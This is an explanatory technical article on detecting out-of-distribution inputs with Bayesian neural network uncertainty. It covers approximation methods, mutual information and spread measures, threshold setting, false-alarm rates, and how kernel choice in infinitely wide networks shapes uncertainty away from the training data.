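# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs with Bayesian Neural Network Uncertainty, and How Training Data and Training Length Affect It

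## What is epistemic uncertainty in a Bayesian neural network?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that turn its input into its output, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Each draw from that distribution gives a complete network, so repeated draws give many predictions for the same input. When these predictions differ, they show epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which network is right given the training data. One of its main uses is out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs so unlike the training data that the network's predictions deserve little trust. How well this works depends on the amount of training data and the length of training, but published results conflict on whether increasing either one helps or hurts.

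An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For example, a network might be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A new cat photograph from that collection is in-distribution. A photograph of a house number is OOD, and none of the network's ten possible answers is correct for it.

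A neural network gives an answer even when an input is unlike its training data. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that converts raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and those numbers cover only the classes in the training data. An even split over the classes could serve as a warning, but the softmax often doesn't produce one. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a two-class problem in which a point far from the training data receives probability 1 for one class. A network that predicts a quantity gives even less indication of uncertainty, since it outputs only a number. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright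 sky. They argue that a high uncertainty score might have allowed the system to make a better decision. In less urgent settings, a person can take over when the network is uncertain. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even if the right model were known, so a prediction can be uncertain even when the input is familiar. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler. Repeated measurements of a table differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler more precise. The textbook's example of epistemic uncertainty is a network trained on pictures of 100 dogs and one cat. The network fails on many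 cats, and adding more cat pictures to the training set would fix the problem.

Kendall and Gal measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high on visually difficult pixels, including a footpath that the network failed to label. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify OOD inputs. A blurred photograph of a cat may be hard for a network to classify even though it resembles the training images. For this reason, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, treats OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty specifically.

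### Steps, batches and epochs

Ordinary training searches for a single good setting of the network's weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training labels. Each update of the weights is called an optimiser step. Using every training example for every step would be slow, so the optimiser normally uses a small group of examples, called a batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual method, which randomly splits the data into equal batches at each epoch and computes one gradient per batch.

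An experiment that varies the amount of data but fixes the number of epochs also varies the number of training updates. With batches of 100, ten epochs take 5,000 updates on 50,000 examples but only 500 on 5,000 examples.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian training keeps a whole distribution over weight settings and updates it by Bayes' rule. For weights $w$ and training data $D$,

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

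The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over the weights before seeing any data, often a Gaussian around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. Their product, rescaled so that it integrates to one, is the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. It is high for weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The prediction is the average of the outputs of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability.

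The denominator in Bayes' rule, the evidence $p(D)$, is the likelihood averaged over every weight setting that the prior allows. Computing it requires an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Blundell and colleagues give two reasons why this integral cannot be computed exactly: the network has a very large number of weights, and the function it computes is not suited to exact integration. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying only two values for each of a million weights would take about $10^{301{,}030}$ evaluations.

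### Four approximations

**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simple distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ until it fits as closely as it can. Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation to learn, which doubles the number of parameters. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p(w)\right).$$

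The first term measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ lies from the prior that is zero when the two are identical. As Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) set out in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, this objective also equals $\log p(D)$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. With a fixed prior, $\log p(D)$ is constant, so raising the objective brings $q$ closer to the posterior without the need to compute the evidence, $p(D)$. At each step, the algorithm draws random noise, scales it by the standard deviations, and adds the means to get a set of weights. It then follows the gradient for both the means and the standard deviations. The quality of the approximation is limited by the family that $q$ comes from. Wild, Ghalebikesabi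 and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that a family of simple Gaussians is unlikely to contain a good approximation to a network's posterior.

**Monte Carlo dropout** estimates uncertainty by keeping dropout on after training. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting, and is normally turned off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani instead run the same input through the trained network $T$ times, with a different random selection each time, and use the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as a measure of uncertainty. The method is popular largely because it needs no change to a network that already uses dropout. They also prove that dropout training amounts to variational inference for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model over functions.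 Critics reply that the resulting approximate posterior reflects the designer's settings more than the data. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) shows that it always has several peaks, even when the exact posterior has one, and that an arbitrary probability of keeping a unit controls its shape. In the simple network that *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) analyses, the variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the magnitude of the target, but not on the number of training examples.

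A **deep ensemble** is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained in the usual way from its own random initial weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network trains on the full training set, in its own random order. In the paper's experiments, the older practice of training each network on a random resample of the data gave worse results, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The networks still differ from one another because a neural network's loss has many low points, and different initial weights lead to different ones. Building the ensemble requires several complete training runs.

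**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** draws samples from the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, simulates its movement over a surface defined by the posterior density, and then accepts or rejects its final position. This requires only the product of prior and likelihood, so there is no need to compute the evidence. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the method on modern image classifiers using 512 specialised processors. Each sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 small simulation steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. They ran the sampler three times, drawing 290 samples per run and discarding the first 50 as warm-up, which took as much computation as over 60 million epochs of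 ordinary training. Even then, nobody can be certain that the sampler has found every important region of the posterior. The runs gave similar predictions on most test images, although some individual weights differed greatly between them. Izmailov and colleagues offer the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and call it impractical for most real uses.

### Which methods are Bayesian in the strict sense

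A method is Bayesian in the strict sense if it fixes a prior before using the data and then computes or approximates the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does this by drawing samples that are guaranteed to converge to the posterior as their number grows without limit. Variational inference approximates the same posterior with the closest match it can find within a restricted family of distributions. For the reasons given above, researchers disagree about whether Monte Carlo dropout is Bayesian in this sense.

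Deep ensembles do not qualify under this definition, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced them as an alternative to Bayesian networks. However, Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average well because its members sit in different high-probability regions of the posterior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove, for an idealised case in which every network reaches the best possible fit, that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes. That prior puts all its weight on the networks that training found, so it does not represent a belief held before seeing the data.

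The label "Bayesian" is a poor guide to how accurately a method approximates Bayesian predictions. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues compared each faster method with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference. An ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as the reference on 91.5% of test images, against 88.8% for variational inference with independent Gaussians, and its class probabilities were also closer to the reference. Much of the literature uses the word "Bayesian" loosely. For example, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) counts both dropout and ensembles as Bayesian deep learning.

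### Turning disagreement into a number

All four methods deliver the same raw material, a set of $T$ predictions for one input $x$. In regression, where the network predicts a quantity, the usual epistemic measure is the predictive spread, the standard deviation of the sampled predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ around their mean $\bar{y}$:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat{y}_t - \bar{y}\right)^2}.$$

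Suppose that five sampled networks predict 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2 for one input. The mean is 10 and the spread is 0.16. For a second input they predict 4, 9, 12, 15 and 10. The mean is again 10, so the final prediction is the same, but the spread is 4.06. Some authors divide by $T$ instead of $T-1$, which would give spreads of 0.14 and 3.63, but the difference hardly matters with a hundred samples. The spread has the units of the predicted quantity and no upper limit, so a value such as 4.06 is hard to interpret without comparing it with the spread on familiar inputs.

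The formula leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal include it by making each sampled network predict a noise variance alongside its main output. The total variance is the variance of the sampled predictions plus the average predicted noise variance. If all the sampled networks are identical, the first term is zero and only the noise term remains.

Classification needs a different measure, because each sampled network returns a list of class probabilities $p_t$. The starting point is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The usual epistemic measure is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

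$$I(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

The first term, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is the aleatoric part, and the difference is epistemic. Four pairs of two-class predictions show how this works, using natural logarithms:

| Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
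|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same averaged prediction, an even split, but mutual information distinguishes them. It reaches its maximum when two networks each assign all their probability to opposite classes. It is zero when both predict 50/50, because their predictions are identical and both indicate that the input is ambiguous.

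Since entropy over $C$ classes never exceeds $\log C$, mutual information cannot either. The limit is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Fellaji and Pennerath divide mutual information by $\log C$ to get a score between 0 and 1. Mutual information estimated from $T$ equally weighted networks also cannot exceed $\log T$, so an ensemble of five is limited to 1.609 however many classes there are.

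The last row of the table matters most for OOD detection. When two networks are certain of the same class, the epistemic measure is zero, whether or not that class is correct. So if every sampled network confidently gives the house number the same label, the measure is as low as it would be for an ordinary photograph of a cat.

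## How does the spread of predictions become an out-of-distribution alarm?

A detector turns the predictive spread into a yes-or-no alarm by comparing it with a threshold. It flags an input as OOD if the spread is above the threshold and accepts it otherwise. Since the spread has no fixed scale, the threshold has to be set using the spreads of familiar inputs.

### The thresholding algorithm

*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple procedure. The user chooses a number of samples $T$ and a false alarm rate $\alpha$ and sets aside some in-distribution inputs as a validation set.

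1. Train the Bayesian network on the training set.
2. Run each validation input through $T$ sampled networks and compute the spread of the $T$ predictions.
3. Set the threshold at the $100(1-\alpha)$ percentile of the validation spreads.
4. Compute the spread of each new input in the same way, and flag the input if its spread exceeds the threshold.

With 1,000 validation inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th smallest spread, so 50 validation inputs lie above it. The validation inputs need no labels, since step 2 uses only the network's predictions. The same steps work for a classifier, with mutual information in place of the spread. Each new input requires $T$ predictions instead of one.

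The network must not have trained on the validation inputs. Training fits the sampled networks to the training set, so they usually agree more on its inputs than on new ones from the same source. A threshold based on training inputs would tend to be too low and cause too many false alarms.

The procedure uses no OOD examples. Ancell and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how the spread will be distributed on the OOD inputs that appear after training. Valdenegro-Toro describes the same problem for detectors that learn from OOD examples. They probably work very well on the OOD dataset they trained on and fail on others, because OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution and no dataset can represent them all. For example, a threshold halfway between the typical spreads for cat photographs and house numbers might be useless for X-rays. The textbook recommends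 training on OOD data only when the user knows what kind of OOD input to expect.

### What the false alarm rate guarantees

If the validation inputs and a new in-distribution input are independent draws from the same source, the new input's spread is equally likely to take any rank among the validation spreads, so it has about a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. This is true however good the network is. A detector that assigned every input a random number would also have a false alarm rate of about 5%, even though it couldn't distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones.

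Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an exact version of this argument. Write $s(x)$ for the spread of a new input and $s(x_1), \dots, s(x_n)$ for the validation spreads. The detector computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flags the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$. The chance of a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$ for a validation set of any size. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower bound, which is less than $1/(n+1)$ below $\alpha$ when no two spreads are equal.

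This guarantee holds on average over the validation sets the user might have collected, but the user has only one. If that set gives a threshold that is too low, the false alarm rate stays too high for as long as the detector runs. Bates and colleagues describe how the actual false alarm rate varies between validation sets with a Beta distribution. For $n = 500$ validation inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ requires more validation data to keep the same relative error. At $\alpha = 0.01$, there is a real chance that the actual rate is above 1.5% even with 1,600 validation inputs.

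The guarantee also depends on the validation data matching the deployment inputs. If the validation photographs show only daylight scenes and the camera also runs at night, the false alarm rate could be far above $\alpha$. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives examples with tabular data, including credit defaults and hospital readmissions. In four datasets, the inputs had changed but the classifier's accuracy had fallen by less than five percentage points. Five standard detectors, none of them based on Bayesian spread, still easily distinguished the new inputs from the old ones.

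Whether such alarms are false depends on what the user wants to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detection on networks of linked data, notes that an example of a known class from a new domain is in-distribution for a user looking for new classes but OOD for one looking for new domains.

### How to measure separation

Choosing a threshold requires no OOD data, but testing the detector does. Ancell and colleagues introduce the separation index, which is the share of OOD test inputs that the detector flags at a fixed $\alpha$, which they set to 0.05. A perfect detector has an index of 1, while one that can't tell OOD inputs from in-distribution inputs has an index of 0.05 because it flags the same share of both.

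The index depends on the choice of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls and the detector flags more inputs of both kinds. Plotting the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random OOD input has a larger spread than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting as half, because it averages the share of OOD inputs above each in-distribution input's spread. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the OOD inputs tend to have the smaller spread.

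AUROC is the standard measure of OOD detection, and Hofman and colleagues use it in their benchmark. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) question whether OOD detection is a good test of epistemic uncertainty. They show that the best possible score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how probable an input is under the OOD and in-distribution data. This ratio does not depend on any network or on how wrong its predictions are. They also compared fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, which let them estimate how much of each prediction's error was avoidable. The methods best at finding avoidable error were not generally the best at OOD detection. The rank correlation between the two was 0.18 for OOD images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for very different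 ones. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, even though it is good evidence that the score works as an OOD alarm.

Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. It is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector flags when it is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores about 0.95 (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026).

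Some papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. Cai and colleagues define it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. This equals one minus the separation index at $\alpha = 0.05$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also uses this definition and reports an average of 66.5% for 14 image classifiers whose uncertainty is measured from their class probabilities, which corresponds to a separation index of only 0.335.

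### Why the upper tail matters more than the mean

A large difference between average spreads does not guarantee a useful detector. Consider the following made-up spreads for 20 in-distribution and 10 OOD inputs:

| Inputs | Spreads | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | eighteen of 1, then 6 and 7 | 1.55 |
| OOD | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8, 9 | 4.5 |

The OOD mean is almost three times the in-distribution mean. But at $\alpha = 0.05$ only one of the 20 in-distribution inputs may lie above the threshold, so the threshold is 6. The detector flags two of the ten OOD inputs, so the separation index is 0.2. The other eight have larger spreads than most in-distribution inputs, but they fall inside the in-distribution range.

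Two unusual in-distribution inputs cause all of this. If they also had a spread of 1, the in-distribution mean would fall only from 1.55 to 1, but the threshold would fall from 6 to 1 and the detector would flag every OOD input.

The AUROC in this example is 0.92, even though the detector misses 80% of the OOD inputs. Eight of the OOD inputs have larger spreads than 18 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, and the other two have larger spreads than all 20, so the average is high. FPR95 also depends heavily on which definition is used. Flagging at least 95% of the OOD inputs means flagging all ten, which requires a threshold below 2 and produces false alarms on 10% of in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is therefore 10% under that definition, but 80% under the one that Cai and colleagues use.

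Real data have upper tails like this. Ancell and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.05$ partly because some of their in-distribution images had abnormally large spreads. With $\alpha = 0$, the largest validation spread would have set the threshold. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of clothing. The score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. The AUROC was 0.97, but some malformed digits had high uncertainty and some clothes had very low uncertainty. A weaker detector can have almost no practical value even when its AUROC is above chance. In one test by Cai and colleagues, a method with an AUROC of 0.611 accepted 91.6% of OOD inputs at the 95% threshold, so its separation index was 0.084, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

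### Errors from limited samples

The spread is itself an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of sampled networks. If the predictions for an input are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of their standard deviation is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(T-1)}}.$$

This error is 7% for $T = 100$, the number Ancell and colleagues use, and 24% for $T = 10$. Many studies use fewer. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) runs its own method and Monte Carlo dropout only five times per input, which would give an error of about 35%. A deep ensemble of five networks has the same problem.

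Suppose that the true spread is 1.0 for a familiar input and 1.3 for an OOD input. The estimates put them in the wrong order less than 1% of the time with 100 samples, but about 22% of the time with ten. This noise lowers the detection rate because it makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. It does not raise the false alarm rate as long as the validation inputs and the new inputs use the same $T$, because the threshold already allows for it. A threshold computed with 100 samples should not be used with ten, since the extra noise can push more familiar inputs over it.

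A separation index $S$ measured on $m$ independent OOD test inputs has a standard error of $\sqrt{S(1-S)/m}$. With $S = 0.5$ and $m = 500$, the standard error is 0.022, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.54. A difference of 0.03 between two such measurements could easily be due to chance. The formula treats the threshold and the network as fixed, but a different validation set would move the threshold, and a different random start would produce a different network. Averaging over several trained networks reduces the effect of the random start, but if they are all tested on the same 500 images, the error from the choice of images remains.

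### Why most alarms can be false

The separation index and AUROC do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Take 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, and a detector with $\alpha = 0.05$ and a separation index of 0.7:

| | OOD | In-distribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| Accepted | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

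The detector catches 70 of the 100 OOD inputs but also raises 495 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi S}{\pi S + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If half of the inputs were OOD, as in a test set with equal numbers of each kind, 93% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. When OOD inputs are rare, catching more of them does little to raise the share of correct alarms. Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct at $\alpha = 0.05$.

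Lowering $\alpha$ helps more, but it raises the threshold, so the detector misses more OOD inputs. If $\alpha = 0.01$ reduced the separation index to 0.5, the detector would catch 50 OOD inputs and raise 99 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be right. With an index of 0.7, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.007 for half the alarms to be right. A validation set of 500 inputs has only three or four spreads above such a threshold, too few to set it accurately.

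A detector can raise more false alarms than a person could review. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of abnormal events in surveillance video at ten frames per second. These detectors used standard image features, not Bayesian networks. With thresholds that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the detectors raised a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour, out of 36,000 frames, even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset.

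## Does Bayesian theory guarantee disagreement on unfamiliar inputs?

A detector based on the predictive spread works only if sampled networks disagree more on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. The usual reason to expect this is that training data constrain the weights only through the network's outputs on the training inputs. Networks with high posterior probability must give similar outputs on those inputs, but they can differ elsewhere without changing the likelihood.

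Functions that fit the training data can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but Bayesian theory does not guarantee that they will. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. If $g$ is the true function, a few training examples are enough for the posterior to put nearly all its probability on $g$. Epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero everywhere, including far from the training data. Bayesian inference has found the right function, but its uncertainty can't be used to detect OOD inputs in this case.

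A neural network can represent many functions, and whether its posterior samples disagree away from the data depends on which of those functions the prior makes likely. This is hard to study in ordinary networks because their posterior can only be approximated, so a bad result could come from either Bayesian inference itself or the approximation.

### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists get around this problem by studying networks with infinitely many units in each hidden layer. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and the terms are random and independent because the weights are random and independent under the prior. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) explains that, by the central limit theorem, the output at any input becomes Gaussian as the number of units grows, if the variance of the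 output weights shrinks in inverse proportion to that number. The outputs at several inputs also become jointly Gaussian, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and later researchers extended it to deeper networks.

A Gaussian process with mean zero depends only on its kernel $k(x, x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The architecture and the weight prior determine the kernel. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule has an exact solution, and the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

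$$k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is the variance that the training data remove. The vector $k_*$ holds the covariance between $x_*$ and each training input. The matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs, which keeps two nearly identical examples from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The term $\sigma^2 I$ accounts for label noise, which makes the data remove less uncertainty. The square root of the whole expression is the predictive spread that infinitely many posterior samples would give.

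For a fixed kernel and noise level, the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs are, not on their labels.

### Why the kernel decides what happens far from the data

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is based on distance:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Every input has a prior variance of 1. Far from all the training inputs, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so the data barely reduce the variance and it stays close to 1.

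Other kernels need not behave this way. The kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$ describes straight lines through the origin with a random slope. The following table gives the posterior variance under both kernels after a single observation at $x = 2$, with $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$:

| New input | Distance from the data | RBF kernel | Straight-line kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
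| −2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Under the straight-line kernel, one observation nearly fixes the slope, and the slope determines the function everywhere. The variance at −2 is the same as at the training input, and at 0 it is lower. A detector using this variance would accept both inputs.

D'Angelo and Henning compare the RBF case to density estimation. They rewrite the second term of the variance as a weighted sum of kernel values, one per training input, which resembles a standard estimate of how common inputs like $x_*$ are in the training data. Epistemic uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the input density. The analogy is loose, and the weights can be negative, although they state otherwise. For example, with noise-free training inputs at 1 and 2 and $\ell = 1$, the input at 2 has a weight of −0.37 for a new input at 0. The variance still returns to its prior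 value far from the data, because this only requires the covariances to fall to zero.

### The kernels of common networks

Most modern networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For one hidden layer, the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\bigl(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\bigr),$$

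where $k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x^\top x'/d$. Here $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the prior variances of the weights and biases, $d$ is the number of input features, and $\cos\theta$ is $k_0(x,x')$ divided by the square root in the formula. Setting $x' = x$ gives a prior variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 k_0(x,x)/2$, which increases with the length of $x$. An input close to the origin therefore starts with less uncertainty than one far away, before any training. The covariance depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so it need not fall to zero with distance.

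Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) tested what this means for detection in a workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* One dataset had 20 training points in two clusters, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Another had 50 points in two concentric rings, with an empty disc in the middle and an empty band between the rings. They treated both as regression problems so that they could compute the posterior exactly. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low near the training points and high in the empty regions. With the ReLU kernel, uncertainty did not follow the data and was not high in the disc or the band. D'Angelo and Henning later extended the paper and showed that several architectures fit the two clusters well but have very different uncertainty elsewhere, so good predictions on familiar inputs are no evidence of good OOD detection.

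To check whether these results extend beyond infinite networks, both papers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small finite ones, running five parallel chains of 5,000 steps and keeping 1,000 samples. Even when the layers were only moderately wide, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite networks. The extended paper found the same problem in classification, where ReLU networks agreed in regions with no training points.

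A small calculation shows that uncertainty under the ReLU kernel can rise between clusters but stay well below its prior level. The calculation places one training point at the centre of each cluster and uses $\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_b^2 = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.02, as in the experiments. With one hidden layer, the spread is 0.14 at the training points and 0.60 halfway between them. The prior spread at the midpoint is 1.22, so the two training points reduce it by about half. Under the RBF kernel with $\ell = 1$, they reduce it by less than 0.1%.

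Some unusual networks have kernels that behave more like the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning show that the kernel of a network with cosine units depends mainly on distance when the inputs or the bias variance are large enough. A network built from radial basis functions also has a kernel similar to the RBF kernel, although its uncertainty decreases far from the origin.

Uncertainty away from the training data depends on the weight prior as well as the architecture. In a one-dimensional test, D'Angelo and Henning ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network with two Gaussian priors, only one of which had a variance that shrank with the layer width. The network fitted the data well with either prior, but its uncertainty elsewhere was very different. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) shows that even a standard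 normal prior on every weight can have a large effect. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, it produces a prior spread of about 1,000 at the origin.

### Does the RBF advantage carry over to images?

In two dimensions the case for distance-based kernels is strong, but on images it largely disappears. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images, and repeated this for five pairs of digits. The OOD inputs were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing:

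| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell = 1$ | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell = 5$ | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $\ell = 10$ | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel matched the RBF kernel on other digits, where the AUROC varied by about 0.06 between pairs, and had the highest score in the table on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explain that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of visual similarity. By this measure, some OOD images are closer to the training images than some test digits are. A short length scale therefore flags real digits as OOD, and a long one accepts OOD images. The guarantee that uncertainty rises with distance is useful only if distance reflects what makes an input unfamiliar.

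The ReLU kernel's high scores do not have the same theoretical explanation. D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the points with the lowest uncertainty, and the images they found barely resembled digits. Although the kernel detected the particular OOD images in the test, low uncertainty did not reliably indicate a familiar input.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) view standard network priors more favourably in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*. They compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide version of the network. On images of house numbers, the mean confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, was 0.718 for the trained network and 0.463 for the Bayesian one. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs from other classes, it was 0.812 and 0.474.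 The Bayesian version was also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 60.9% against 57.6%. They conclude that neural networks are overconfident partly because of ordinary training, not only because of the prior. However, the Bayesian version was less confident on CIFAR-10 too, so its lower confidence on OOD images doesn't by itself mean that it separates them better from CIFAR-10 images.

### The trade-off between generalisation and detection

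A prior that keeps uncertainty high away from the data may make the model generalise less well. D'Angelo and Henning argue that a prior helps a model generalise by ruling out functions, whereas OOD detection needs many different functions to remain possible away from the data.

Their example is a sine wave with 35 noisy training points. A periodic kernel builds in the fact that the function repeats, while an RBF kernel does not. The periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, and it also explained the training data better. But it treats inputs at the same point in the cycle as equivalent, so its uncertainty stays low however far an input is from the training data.

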